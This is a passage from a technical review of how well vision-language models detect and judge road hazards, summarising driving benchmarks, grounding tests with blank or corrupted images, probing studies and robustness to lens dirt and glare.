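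A sentence can get a high similarity score for being on the right subject and still be wrong in a way that matters on the road. If each vector simply counts the words in a sentence, "A dog crosses from left to right" and "A dog crosses from right to left" have a similarity of exactly 1, because they contain the same words. Modern software also takes word order into account, but the two sentences still have nearly everything in common, and the driver needs to know which side the dog is coming from. The same problem affects negation ("a child is in the road", "no child is in the road") and distance. A correct but brief answer such as "animal ahead" can score lower than a detailed description that has the direction backwards.

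*2COOOL* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a second competition in 2025, which used about 700 clips and asked for a written report of each incident. The leaderboard averaged SPICE, METEOR and CIDEr-D, which score a report by its overlap with human-checked reference texts. The organisers considered such measures insufficient on their own and planned for experts to rank the best entries.

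The system in *Hierarchical Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Incident Reports from Dashcam Videos* (Yokoi, Sasaki and Yamaguchi, 2025) came second among 29 entries, scoring 0.150 to the winner's 0.152. It used large open models, GLM-4.5V and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. Two accurate reports of one incident can share few phrases, so a score of 0.150 does not mean that 85 per cent of the reports were wrong. Three people compared the team's candidate reports without knowing which method had produced them, and found no significant difference between candidates that scored 0.145 and 0.150. In one comparison, a judge chose a report that gave the direction in which a small dog crossed the road over one that said only that it walked across. The system sometimes confused left and right.

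The researchers first gave a model the whole video at once, which was expensive and often missed the critical event. They got better results by describing every tenth frame, using a text-only model to locate the incident, and then examining the frames around it closely. This works well for writing a report after a crash, but not for a car on the road, which has to respond before the later frames are available.

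### Judging danger on Bangladeshi roads

BD-HazardVLM, the set of 500 Bangladeshi road images from the first section, tests whether models can both name and judge hazards. Al Maruf and colleagues asked each model whether a major hazard was present, which of twelve categories it belonged to, whether the risk was immediate or latent, how severe it was, and what the driver should do. They tested three small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and MiniCPM-V-4.6. They stored the parameters of the first two with fewer bits to fit them into memory, which can reduce accuracy.

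The table compares the models with a baseline program that gives the most common correct answer for every image. The baseline scores are calculated from the label counts that Al Maruf and colleagues published.

| Question | Accuracy of the three models | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|
| Is a major hazard present? | 88.0–89.2% | 89.0% ("yes") |
| Which category? | 27.6–38.2% | 41.0% ("rickshaw or easybike") |
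| Immediate or latent? | 1.6–12.4% | 80.8% ("latent") |

The yes-or-no scores are almost uninformative, for the reasons given in the first section. On category and timing, no model beats a program that always gives the same answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had the best category score, itself gave one answer for most images. It chose "rickshaw or easybike" (an easybike is a three-wheeled electric taxi) for 426 of the 500, though this was the main hazard in only 205. When the real danger was a pedestrian, a damaged road surface or a bus blocking the view, the answer often depended on the most noticeable vehicle.

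The severity scores look better, but the models missed most of the high-severity hazards, which is a more dangerous error. InternVL3-8B had the highest accuracy, at 61.2 per cent, but recognised none of the 58 high-severity cases. It answered "medium" for most images, which was often right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognised 3 of the 58. MiniCPM-V-4.6 recognised 13, but it also labelled many milder scenes as severe and had the lowest overall severity accuracy, at 49.8 per cent.

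The timing scores need more caution. MiniCPM-V-4.6 was right on only 8 of the 500 images (1.6 per cent). It answered "both" for 283 images and "immediate" for the other 217. "Both" was a permitted answer, but the annotators never used it. They labelled 404 images as latent, 41 as immediate and 55 as having no risk. A single photograph does not show how fast the car or a pedestrian is moving, so people could reasonably disagree about whether someone at the kerb is an immediate danger. The low score therefore shows that the model used the categories differently from the annotators, and is only partial evidence that it cannot foresee danger.

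Al Maruf and colleagues' labelling method adds to this doubt. Four undergraduates each labelled a quarter of the images, and two of them then reviewed all 500, including their own. No two people labelled the same image independently, so there is no measure of how often two people would agree on timing or severity. This matters less for the missed severe cases, since a model that never recognises a severe case would do badly under almost any reasonable labelling.

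The models recommended safe but vague actions, often advising the driver to slow down and prepare to brake. They had trouble choosing advice specific to the scene, such as watching the area hidden behind a bus or not overtaking. Between 67 and 73 per cent of the answers shared at least one action with the annotators' list, but at most 1.6 per cent matched the whole list.

### Crashes, near-crashes and snow

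A photograph cannot show a car drifting out of its lane, so other researchers test models on video. *Are Vision LLMs Road-Ready?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DVBench, a test built from recordings of ordinary Americans driving between 2010 and 2013. Half of its 4,000 five-second clips show normal driving, 40 per cent show a crash and 10 per cent show a near-crash. About 10,000 multiple-choice questions cover what is in the scene and what is happening in it.

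Models can score points on multiple-choice tests by guessing, and many favour a particular position, such as the first option. Zeng and colleagues therefore asked each question several times, moved the correct answer to a different position each time, and gave credit only if the model was right every time. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random gets credit one time in four under ordinary scoring and one time in 256 under this rule.

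Under the stricter rule, Qwen2-VL-7B fell from 36.2 to 10.6 per cent, and the best of the 14 open models, LLaVA-OneVision-72B, fell from 45.0 to 35.7 per cent. Some failures came from the wording of the questions. When Zeng and colleagues defined technical terms, such as what counts as a junction, Qwen2-VL-7B rose to 25.1 per cent, although the average gain across the models was only 1.8 points. The best model then scored 36.8 per cent.

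When given definitions, models did much better on environmental conditions such as weather, where the best score was 76.7 per cent, than on the manoeuvres of road users, where the best was 30.0 per cent. MiniCPM-V had the best score on risk and hazard questions, at 53.4 per cent. The test was harder than driving itself because the clips were only 432 by 324 pixels and Zeng and colleagues removed questions that every model got right or every model got wrong. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they do not measure the share of road situations that a model understands.

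After training on 2,880 of the benchmark's driving questions and answers, Qwen2-VL-7B improved from 25.1 to 36.0 per cent, close to the score of a model ten times its size without this training. The smaller Qwen2-VL-2B improved from 25.5 to 30.7 per cent. The gains may be smaller on new roads, because the training questions came from the same benchmark as the test questions.

Awad, Kosireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Traffic Scene Understanding in Inclement Winter Weather*, also found that models recognized weather more accurately than events. Their AWDB benchmark has 509 dashcam-style clips, divided into four groups by whether they show snow and whether they show a hazardous event. The open and commercial models they tested had an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99 in judging whether a clip showed winter weather, but 0.51 to 0.79 in judging whether it showed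 an accident. If about half the clips contained an accident, the weakest model did about as well as random guessing.

A model can recognise snow from one frame, but to recognise an accident it must usually detect a change between frames, and a short impact can fall between the sampled frames. Awad and colleagues sampled the clips at one and at five frames per second. The higher rate generally improved the models' descriptions, particularly those of the open models, but it also gives a model five times as many images to process, and the added delay matters in a moving car.

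### GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and the newest models

Small models might be too weak for these tasks. Manalu, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving*, tested 25 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, on 1,709 dashcam clips of rare and dangerous events. The test, DashBench, covers 88 categories of event, including collisions, near-misses, rule violations and loss of control. Each model saw 16 frames per clip, and the clips averaged 7.7 seconds, so the models saw about two frames per second.

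Manalu and colleagues asked the models about each clip in several ways. A separate language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each written answer with a reference description and accepted it only if it described the same event, with the right cause, road users and timing. On a sample of 100 answers, its decisions agreed almost perfectly with those of human judges. The table gives the percentage of clips that each of three models got right.

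| Request | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL, 235 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say what is unusual | 20.0 | 32.4 | 18.7 |
| Say what is dangerous | 36.9 | 35.3 | 20.2 |
| Describe the frames in detail | 31.2 | 29.8 | 16.8 |
| Find the hazard, given a definition and examples | 39.2 | 35.0 | 21.7 |
| Say whether there is an unusual or dangerous event | 97.8 | 94.9 | 72.0 |
| Explain the previous answer | 46.5 | 39.6 | 25.9 |

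GPT-5 reported an unusual or dangerous event in 97.8 per cent of the clips but explained it correctly in fewer than half. The 97.8 per cent measures recall and is weak evidence of good judgement, because every clip in the test contains such an event and a program that always answers yes would score 100 per cent. The test includes no ordinary driving, so it cannot be used to work out a false-alarm rate.

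The explanation score of 46.5 per cent is more informative, though it does not mean that GPT-5 failed to notice the other 53.5 per cent of hazards. An answer that describes the right collision but blames the wrong car counts as a failure. Manalu and colleagues also found more serious errors, in which fluent descriptions left out the hazard or included vehicles or actions not in the video. Changing "unusual" to "dangerous" in the question raised GPT-5's score from 20.0 to 36.9 per cent, so a developer could get very different impressions of the same model from two reasonable questions.

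Giving the models only the frames around the hazard did not substantially improve their answers, which suggests that irrelevant frames were not the main problem. Models with further training on driving data did no better overall than general models. Such training did improve results on DVBench, but there the training and test questions came from the same source and had the same format.

Competition results show how much engineering can raise a score. *AUTOPILOT VQA* (Damodharan, Alshami and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest on more than 600 dashcam clips of collisions, near-misses and uneventful driving. Entrants answered up to 28 questions per clip, from the weather to who could have prevented the incident. Their score was the average accuracy across questions. The best of 59 teams reached 0.658, and the next two were within half a percentage point. Many entries scored 0.39 to 0.40.

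A program can also raise this kind of average by always giving the same answer. The road is dry in 83 per cent of the clips, so a program that always answers "dry" would usually be right about the road surface without seeing the video. Damodharan and colleagues expect questions about causes and fault to be harder than questions about weather, but they do not publish accuracy for each question or a human score.

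One strong entry also shows how a contest can penalise caution. Samsung Research's *Samsung R&D Institute Ukraine's Visual Intelligence Team at CVPR 2026* describes a system built on Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The team replaced its "unknown" answers with answers combined from several runs, and its public score rose from 0.638 to 0.650. A contest entry loses no points by guessing instead of leaving a blank, but in a car, "unknown" could prompt the planner to slow down, while a confident wrong answer would give it no such warning.

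No hazard-recognition score for a GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 model seems to have appeared by early December 2026. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash belong to earlier generations, so their scores are not evidence of what the strongest current models can do. The closest evidence comes from *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), in which four general-purpose models steered a real Toyota Corolla round a 127-metre course of cones in a car park without traffic, with a safety driver ready to brake. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 completed 45 per cent of it, xAI's Grok 4.6 11 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 6 per cent. Each model had only one series of up to three attempts, so the ranking could easily change with more trials.

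### From seeing to deciding

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AutoDriDM* that existing tests focus too much on perception and do not measure decisions properly. They propose a set of questions that progresses from perception to decision. A revised version, *Drive-P2D* (2026), has 6,650 questions on individual objects, whole scenes and decisions. SCD-Bench, a related test that Al Maruf and colleagues mention, examines how models respond to ambiguous, misleading or unsafe driving instructions.

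The results from DVBench suggest that models better at perception also tend to be better at reasoning. Across its 14 models, the overall scores for the two have a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. However, the reasoning questions mostly concern what is happening and why, so a model can answer them well without being able to choose what the car should do next.

BD-HazardVLM includes recommended actions, and the order reverses for these. Al Maruf and colleagues scored the actions by dividing the number that both the model and the annotators listed by the number that either listed. If the annotators chose "slow down" and "monitor occlusion" and the model chose "slow down" and "prepare to brake", they share one action out of three, so the score is 33 per cent.

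| Model | Correct hazard category | Average action score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.2% | 22.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 35.0% | 25.8% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.6 | 27.6% | 29.9% |

Of the three models, MiniCPM-V-4.6 was the worst at identifying the hazard but the best at choosing actions. The model with the highest recognition score gave the worst advice. This is too small a sample to establish a general rule, and since general advice to slow down suits most of these images, a model can score points for it without identifying the hazard.

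The cone course separates the two abilities more clearly, because the models explained their decisions. Eight of the eleven attempts ended at the first turn, where the models misread which side of a line of cones the lane was on. After its second attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly explained that its mistake was relying on the colour of the cones. It began its third attempt by stating that it would ignore colour and follow the line of cones as the left boundary, but then gave two commands to drive straight ahead and ended up in the same place as before. GPT-6 Astra did act on its own diagnosis. After drifting off the course once, it proposed moving more slowly near bends, and on the next attempt it kept to between 0.5 and 0.8 metres per second and looked at the camera images 33 times instead of 13.

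### One hazard in a thousand frames

Nearly all these tests contain far more hazards than ordinary driving does. On the road, as the first section explained, false alarms can outnumber real warnings, even for a detector that would do very well in these tests. For example, if one frame in 1,000 shows a hazard, a detector with a recall of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would raise about 53 false alarms for every real warning.

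Out of 100,000 frames, 100 show a hazard and the detector reports 95 of them. The other 99,900 are harmless, and it raises an alarm for 5 per cent of these, or 4,995. It therefore gives 5,090 alerts, of which 95 are right, or about 2 per cent. In general, if p is the share of frames with a hazard, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate:

share of alerts that are right = (r × p) / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

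Better recall would hardly help, because almost all the alerts come from harmless frames. Even a detector that found all 100 hazards would be right in only 2 per cent of its alerts. For half of the alerts to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall about fiftyfold, to about 0.1 per cent. At the original rate, a detector that checks one frame per second would raise about three false alarms a minute, and a driver would soon ignore it or switch it off.

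Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring the model to detect the hazard in two frames in a row. If mistakes in successive frames were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall to 0.25 per cent (0.05²), recall would fall to about 90 per cent (0.95²), and about 27 per cent of alerts would be right. In practice they are not independent, because a shadow that looks like a pedestrian in one frame usually looks like one in the next. Waiting for the second frame also delays the warning.

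The tests above contain too few harmless scenes to show whether a model's false-alarm rate is as low as 0.1 per cent. BD-HazardVLM has 55 images without a major hazard, so one false alarm gives a rate of 1.8 per cent. AUTOPILOT VQA has about 160 clips without an incident, so one false alarm gives 0.6 per cent, and DashBench has no harmless scenes.

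## Do they answer from the picture or from what is usually true?

A model that advises slowing down near a junction will often be right, whether or not it has used the image. It has learned from text that cars usually go straight ahead and that drivers should slow down in fog. Such an expectation, called a language prior, lets a model answer a question about an image without using the image. An answer has visual grounding if it depends on what the image shows. The scores in the previous section mostly do not distinguish grounded answers from those based on a language prior, because a correct answer scores the same either way.

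Relying on a language prior is sometimes appropriate. A model that warns about a hidden pedestrian near a stopped bus is using what it has learned about buses. The warning is still grounded if it depends on the bus, so removing the bus from the image should make the warning disappear.

### Blank the image, change it, or negate the question

Researchers test for grounding by changing the input and checking whether the answer changes as it should. The simplest test replaces the image with a black one. A grounded model should then say that it cannot tell. If it has to choose an answer, it should do no better than a person guessing without the picture. Such guesses score well when one answer is common, so the useful figure is the difference between the scores with and without the image.

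A more precise test is to change only one thing in the image. If researchers add fog to a clear scene, the model's answer to "Should the driver turn on the headlights?" should change, but its answer to "Is there a traffic light?" should stay the same unless the fog hides the light.

Negating the question checks whether the model responds to what the question means. "Is it safe to enter the junction?" and "Is it unsafe to enter the junction?" need opposite answers for the same image. Suppose a model answers a share a of ordinary yes-or-no questions correctly, ignores the negation in a share f of the negated ones, and otherwise makes mistakes at the same rate:

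accuracy on negated questions = (1 − f) × a + f × (1 − a)

A model that gets 80 per cent of ordinary questions right will get 80 per cent of negated questions right if it always accounts for the negation, 20 per cent if it never does, and 50 per cent if it does so half the time. A score near 50 per cent on negated questions can therefore come from a model that is good at ordinary questions but often ignores the word "not".

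### The same score with a black image

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, ICCV 2025) introduced DriveBench, a test with 19,200 images and 20,498 questions about what is in a scene, what will happen next and what the car should do. The researchers tested 12 models under 17 conditions: clean images, black images and 15 kinds of corruption, including fog, darkness, water on the lens, motion blur, a failed camera and data errors.

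In the source data, the right answer to questions about the car's own next movement was "going ahead" 78.6 per cent of the time, so Xie and colleagues resampled the questions to even out the answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about how another road user is moving. People scored 93.3 per cent on these with clean images.

| Model | With the image | With a black image |
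|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5, 4.2 billion parameters | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 7 billion | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3, 4.2 billion | 54.5 | 17.5 |

LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" whatever the image showed, so its score of 50 per cent is the share of cars that were going ahead. Other models could use clues in the question, which named a camera and a position in its image, such as the point (480, 520). A car near the middle of the front camera's view is probably in the same lane and going the same way.

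The models at the bottom of the table behaved better, even though their scores fell sharply when the image was blacked out. They either relied on the image or declined to answer without it, which the test counts as a mistake. But Qwen2-VL with 72 billion parameters was inconsistent. Its accuracy on questions about the car's own behaviour rose from 23.0 to 36.5 per cent with the black image.

Corrupted images gave a similar result. People became much less accurate, while most models hardly changed. The same models had done equally well with no image at all, so their steady accuracy is not evidence of robustness. Many of them could detect the corruption, but they answered as if the image were clear unless the question mentioned it. Qwen2-VL with 7 billion parameters, for example, named the type of weather corruption correctly 76.7 per cent of the time. When Xie and colleagues mentioned the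 corruption in the question, most models became less accurate, GPT-4o by 8 points in snow and 13 in darkness, and some answered that they could not determine how the object was moving.

The problem was even harder to see in written answers than in multiple-choice ones. Xie and colleagues had another language model grade the models' driving advice out of 100. GPT-4o scored 75.8 with clean images and 73.2 with black images.

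### Opposite biases behind similar scores

Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, combined blank images, altered weather and negated questions in one test. It has 520 images and 26,788 yes-or-no questions about bad weather and junctions, mostly phrased from the driver's point of view. A program derived the correct answers from the images' existing labels, so the test can sometimes mark an answer wrong because it conflicts with a rule, not because the model misread the scene.

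They tested six open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. One of their measures, the affirmation gap, is a model's accuracy on questions whose right answer is "yes" minus its accuracy on questions whose right answer is "no". A model that tends to say "yes" has a positive gap. The table gives the gap in percentage points and the other results as percentages. All columns but the last come from the weather questions.

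| Model | Accuracy | Affirmation gap | Answers that changed with the weather | Accuracy on negated questions | Accuracy on hazard questions at junctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream 2B | 60.1 | +29.5 | 13.4 | 36.6 | 34.0 |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.7 | −42.0 | 28.1 | 43.2 | 47.7 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 66.7 | +2.0 | 39.3 | 48.6 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.2 | −6.2 | 34.2 | 73.4 | 56.6 |
| InternVL3 8B | 75.8 | +18.4 | 27.9 | 52.2 | 80.9 |
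| LLaVA-OV 8B | 78.3 | −7.0 | 32.6 | 44.2 | 52.7 |

SmolVLM and PaliGemma have the same overall accuracy but would behave very differently in a car. PaliGemma is about equally accurate on questions that need a "yes" and questions that need a "no". SmolVLM is right on 85.8 per cent of the "no" questions but only 43.8 per cent of the "yes" questions, so as a warning system it would miss more than half of what it should report. Moondream has the opposite bias, and its gap between the two kinds of question widens to +39.5 points at junctions. The bias can also depend on the subject, as SmolVLM's gap almost vanishes at junctions (−3.2 points).

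Gangisetty and colleagues made versions of 24 clear scenes with fog, rain and snow. The models changed their answers in 13.4 to 39.3 per cent of cases. These figures include changes for better or worse, and many questions should keep the same answer in any weather. PaliGemma changed its answers most often but was only fourth or fifth in accuracy, so frequent changes do not prove good judgement. Moondream's 13.4 per cent is more informative, because the model also got only 36.6 per cent of questions about clear scenes right and recommended bad-weather precautions on clear days.

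Five of the six models scored between 36.6 and 52.2 per cent on negated questions, around or below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. By the formula above, LLaVA-OV's 44.2 per cent is what a model with its ordinary accuracy would score if it ignored the negation about 60 per cent of the time. For Qwen2.5-VL, which scored 73.4 per cent, the same estimate is about 5 per cent. A driver who asks "Is it not safe to overtake?" could get the wrong answer from most of these models.

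At junctions, the models recognised what was there with 78 to 87 per cent accuracy, but their accuracy in judging whether it was a hazard fell as low as 34.0 per cent. When Gangisetty and colleagues asked for explanations, the explanations for wrong answers usually contained general safety advice or claims about the scene that the image did not support, such as a wet road or a blocked view.

Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters can do well on negation, as Qwen2.5-VL did, or on hazards, where InternVL3 scored 80.9 per cent. However, Qwen2.5-VL scored 24 points lower than InternVL3 on hazards, and InternVL3 did little better than chance on negation. These strengths also didn't hold everywhere. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on negated questions fell to 56.8 per cent on a second set of junction images, and all the models that Al Maruf and colleagues tested, including InternVL3, reported a major hazard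 in a Bangladeshi scene that had none. Developers therefore have to test each skill separately, on the kind of road where the model will be used.

The models still make some use of images. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a multiple-choice test on driving in different regions, compares normal, blurred and missing images. The three stronger models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, lost 11 to 17 points without the image but only 1 to 4 points when it was blurred. They seem to use the general layout of a scene and little of its detail. That is enough for many road questions, but it could cause them to miss a small sign of danger, such as a child's feet visible under a bus.

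### Where the information gets lost

A wrong answer does not reveal whether it came from a perceptual or a cognitive failure, the two kinds that the first section described. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* gives a way to tell them apart. The researchers used a driving simulator to make images that were identical except for one thing, such as whether a pedestrian was ahead, at distances from 5 to 50 metres. They ran six small models on the images and recorded the vectors inside each model, layer by layer. They then trained a probe, a very simple classifier, to tell the two kinds of image apart from a vector f alone:

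score = w · f + b

The probe learns the weights w and the constant b, and a positive score means "pedestrian". It can succeed only if the model's vectors already separate the two cases cleanly. If both the probe and the model fail, the information did not reach the end of the model in usable form, and the failure is perceptual. If the probe succeeds but the model answers wrongly, the failure is cognitive.

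The probes detected almost perfectly whether a pedestrian was present at distances up to 20 metres. They did worse from 30 to 50 metres, and the loss of accuracy arose in the image encoder. At 30 metres, the pedestrian measured 49 by 92 pixels in a 1,920-pixel frame and a traffic barrel 34 by 43. The language model also receives the question, which specifies the object to find, and its middle layers recovered some, but not all, of the faint signal.

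A pedestrian's walking direction was much harder to decode than their presence. The probes could not decode it well from any model, even at close range. This gap is serious because a person walking towards the lane is more dangerous than one walking away from it.

Cognitive failures also occurred at close range. With a truck five metres ahead, a probe could detect from InternVL3.5's vectors which of the truck's indicators was flashing, but the model's own answers were close to chance.

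The models all had fewer than 4 billion parameters, and most of the images were simulated. A probe this simple can also miss information that the model stores in a more complicated way. The results for presence seem to hold outside the simulator. The probes trained on simulated pedestrians at five metres were right on 82 to 98 per cent of real photographs taken at about that distance.

Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, found cognitive failure in larger models too when they answered questions about safety. Their test, SSU-Bench, includes 60 pairs of everyday images that differ only in one region, typically under 3 per cent of the picture. For example, a traffic light turns red, a crack appears in a helmet, or a detergent pod replaces the food on a child's saucer. For each pair, the models answered a perception question, such as "Is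 the traffic light red?", and judged whether what the user wanted to do was safe.

The three main models, with 8, 12 and 32 billion parameters, answered the perception question correctly for both images in 48 to 51 of the 60 pairs, but judged safety correctly for both in only 15 to 28. Altogether, they judged dangerous images safe 78 times. In 61 of those cases, the same model had answered the perception question correctly.

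To find where the model lost information about the hazard, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues copied internal vectors from its run on the harmless image into its run on the dangerous one, and checked which copies switched the verdict to "safe". In the early layers, the verdict depended on the vectors for the altered region. In the middle layers, it depended on the vectors for the text after the image, including the question. In the late layers, it depended on the vector for the last token, from which the model produces its answer.

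When a model saw a hazard but missed it in judging safety, the signal in the altered region of the image was as strong as usual. But only 9 to 20 per cent as much of that signal reached the text after the image as in the pairs the model judged correctly. With the perception question, which named the hazard instead of asking about safety in general, the figure was 75 to 85 per cent. Asking about each hazard by name is only a partial remedy, because nobody can list in advance every object that might turn up in a lane.

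Strengthening the text's attention to the most relevant tenth of the image tokens recovered 32 of 59 such hazards, while the best alternative tested recovered 18. This fix requires access to the model's internal calculations, so a developer could apply it to an open model but not to one available only through a company's servers.

### Blur, glare and dirt on the lens

Bad images make these weaknesses worse. Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, applied seven kinds of corruption to 2,000 road photographs at five strengths. The model was CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a sentence but does not write text. Richards compared each photograph with descriptions of dangerous scenes ("a cyclist in the lane") and safe ones ("a clear lane ahead"):

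hazard score = best match with a dangerous description − best match with a safe one

A positive score counts as a hazard. The table gives the percentage of images for which the corruption reversed the verdict.

| Corruption | From hazard to safe | From safe to hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 20.1 | 4.2 |
| Gaussian blur | 13.5 | 2.7 |
| Low light | 12.0 | 3.4 |
| JPEG compression | 10.2 | 0.7 |
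| Fog | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Lower resolution | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Part of the image covered | 2.5 | 15.3 |

Most corruptions made CLIP miss hazards, fog caused missed hazards and false alarms about equally, and covering part of the image mainly caused false alarms. Richards compared each verdict with CLIP's verdict on the clean photograph, which may have been wrong, so these figures measure how stable the verdicts were, not how accurate.

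How dangerous a covered lens is depends on which part of the view is covered. In *Hidden Hazards*, Guo and Song (2026) added dirt or glare to the front camera's images in 691 recorded scenes with a road user in the car's path. They placed it either directly over the road user or, at the same height and strength, on the far side of the frame. Then they compared the paths that three vision-language-action models planned.

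AutoVLA's planned path hit a road user in 16.1 per cent of scenes with clean images, 16.9 per cent with dirt away from the road user, and 20.9 per cent with dirt covering the road user. Unlike a careful human driver, the model did not slow down for the part of the road it could not see. Among the plans that collided only because of the dirt, 92.3 per cent went farther than the plan for the clean image, by an average of 5.4 metres. Impromptu-VLA also planned to travel farther when the dirt covered the road user.

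By day, Qwen-Drive-1.0 slowed down when dirt or glare hid the road user, and its collision rate did not rise significantly. Fog raised the rate from 2.4 to about 11 per cent, but it had no effect on a second set of scenes. At night, dirt over the road user raised the rate by 9 percentage points compared with dirt elsewhere.

The models receive several recent frames, and they performed much better when the problem had only just appeared. When strong glare affected only the latest of four frames, AutoVLA's collision rate stayed at 16.6 per cent. Guo and Song used this to design a repair that needs no training. It replaces the damaged region, or the whole frame if more than a quarter of it is damaged, with the last clean view. On new scenes with dirt over the road user, one version of the repair lowered AutoVLA's collision rate from 25.6 to 21.5 per cent and Qwen-Drive's from 13.4 to 7.3 per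 cent.

However, the clean view was two seconds old. The cars in the original 691 scenes had a median speed of 1.9 metres per second, so they had typically moved less than four metres in that time. At 50 kilometres per hour a car covers 28 metres in two seconds, so the repair would show the hazard much farther away than it is.

### Moving and unusual objects

A model can misjudge even a clear image when written words in view, or its expectations about how objects move, override what it sees. Taniguchi, Saito and Hashimoto (2026), in *Towards Safer Mobile Agents*, tested such expectations with MovSafeBench. They used image-editing software to insert people, motorcycles, bicycles, cones, rocks, debris and animals into 400 photographs, half from driving and half from a data set for guide-dog robots, producing 7,254 images. For each image, seven models chose whether to go left, straight on or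 right, so guessing would score about 33 per cent.

| Scenario | Average of seven models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 55.6% | 61.1% |
| Stationary objects block the other directions | 45.1% | 86.1% |
| An object ahead is moving to one side | 24.8% | 87.8% |
| An object enters from the edge of the image | 46.4% | 77.8% |
| A distant object lies in the safe direction | 37.3% | 72.8% |

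The inserted objects made the task harder for the models but easier for people, because they showed which ways were blocked. The models did worst when the objects were moving, and were right less often than chance. A still image shows movement only through the way an object faces. For example, a deer in the middle of the road facing left is about to move left, so the safe choice is to pass behind it on the right. The low scores fit the probing result that small models barely represent which way a pedestrian is walking. LLaVA-NeXT with 13 billion parameters scored 62.1 per cent with stationary objects and 2.0 per cent with moving ones. Going straight on was never correct in the moving scenes, so a model that habitually chooses it would score close to zero.

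Unusual objects affected the models' scores less than movement did. The models averaged 43.4 per cent with common objects and 40.4 per cent with unusual ones. They did better with rocks (47.8 per cent) than with people (42.9 per cent), but part of that difference comes from the mix of scenarios, because rocks never appeared in the moving scenes.

### Driving without a camera

If language priors can produce a sensible answer, they might also produce a sensible driving path. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) tested this with the 3-billion-parameter version of Impromptu-VLA, which receives one front image and a text description of the car's speed and its movement over the last three seconds.

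On recorded drives, the model's average displacement error was 0.311 metres with the image and 0.333 metres when He and colleagues removed it. In ordinary driving, the car's recent movement predicts the next three seconds almost as well as the camera does. A low average displacement error on such drives is therefore very weak evidence that a model would notice a hazard.

The model also drove in a simulator that puts obstacles in the car's way. Removing the image lowered its safety score by 14.6 per cent, twice the relative change on recorded drives. In one scene with a vehicle stopped in the lane, the model slowed down when it had the image and drove on when it did not. So the model did use the image, but it still crashed in 76.6 per cent of the simulator runs with it, compared with 79.3 per cent without it.

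Some of the other changes had odd effects. Reducing the image's resolution by 90 per cent lowered the safety score by 31.5 per cent, more than removing the image did, so a bad image may be worse than none. Shuffling large blocks of the encoded image raised the score by 8 per cent, perhaps because it made the model more cautious. He and colleagues tested only one model and give no margins of error, so small differences between conditions may be chance. They altered only what the model saw. The next section covers tests that edit the reasoning a model writes before its path.

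### Do larger or fine-tuned models do better?

These results could be because the models were too small, too old or too general. The evidence on size is mixed. In DriveBench, Qwen2-VL with 72 billion parameters was hardly more accurate than the version with 7 billion, at 60.0 against 59.0 per cent, but the larger model depended far more on the image. In MovSafeBench, Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion parameters scored higher overall than the version with 7 billion, at 50.3 against 41.5 per cent, but lower on moving objects, at 33.1 against 55.8 per cent. GPT-4o, the only commercial model in DriveBench, did just as well with black images as with the real ones.

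SSU-Bench gives the clearest evidence that size alone does not fix the problem. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found that models of 3 to 32 billion parameters get from image to verdict in the same way. Two newer models, Gemma-4-26B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, together judged 56 dangerous images safe, though they had recognised the danger in 47 of them.

Further training on driving data has helped less than one might expect. Xie and colleagues tested two such models in DriveBench. Dolphins scored higher without images than with them on all four kinds of task. DriveLM did better on driving questions like those it was trained on, but mostly because it had learned the expected answer format. In the probing study, the driving model DriveFusionQA lost distant objects much as the general models did. The newer *Qwen-Drive-1.0* is more encouraging. It averaged 53.96 on general tests of spatial understanding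 and object location, compared with 52.99 for Qwen3.5-4B, so driving data at least did not damage those skills. It also tends to slow down when something blocks its view by day, which is a more useful sign because the car needs to do this.

The best evidence for the reply comes from *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026). It gave the general model Gemma-4-12B 2,991 driving questions without their images and allowed it to abstain. The model abstained on 2,884 of them, or 96 per cent, which is close to what a grounded model should do. Part of the improvement over DriveBench may come from the question format, because DriveBench's multiple-choice example offers only three directions of travel and no "I can't tell" option. A missing image is also much easier to detect than a smear over one pedestrian.

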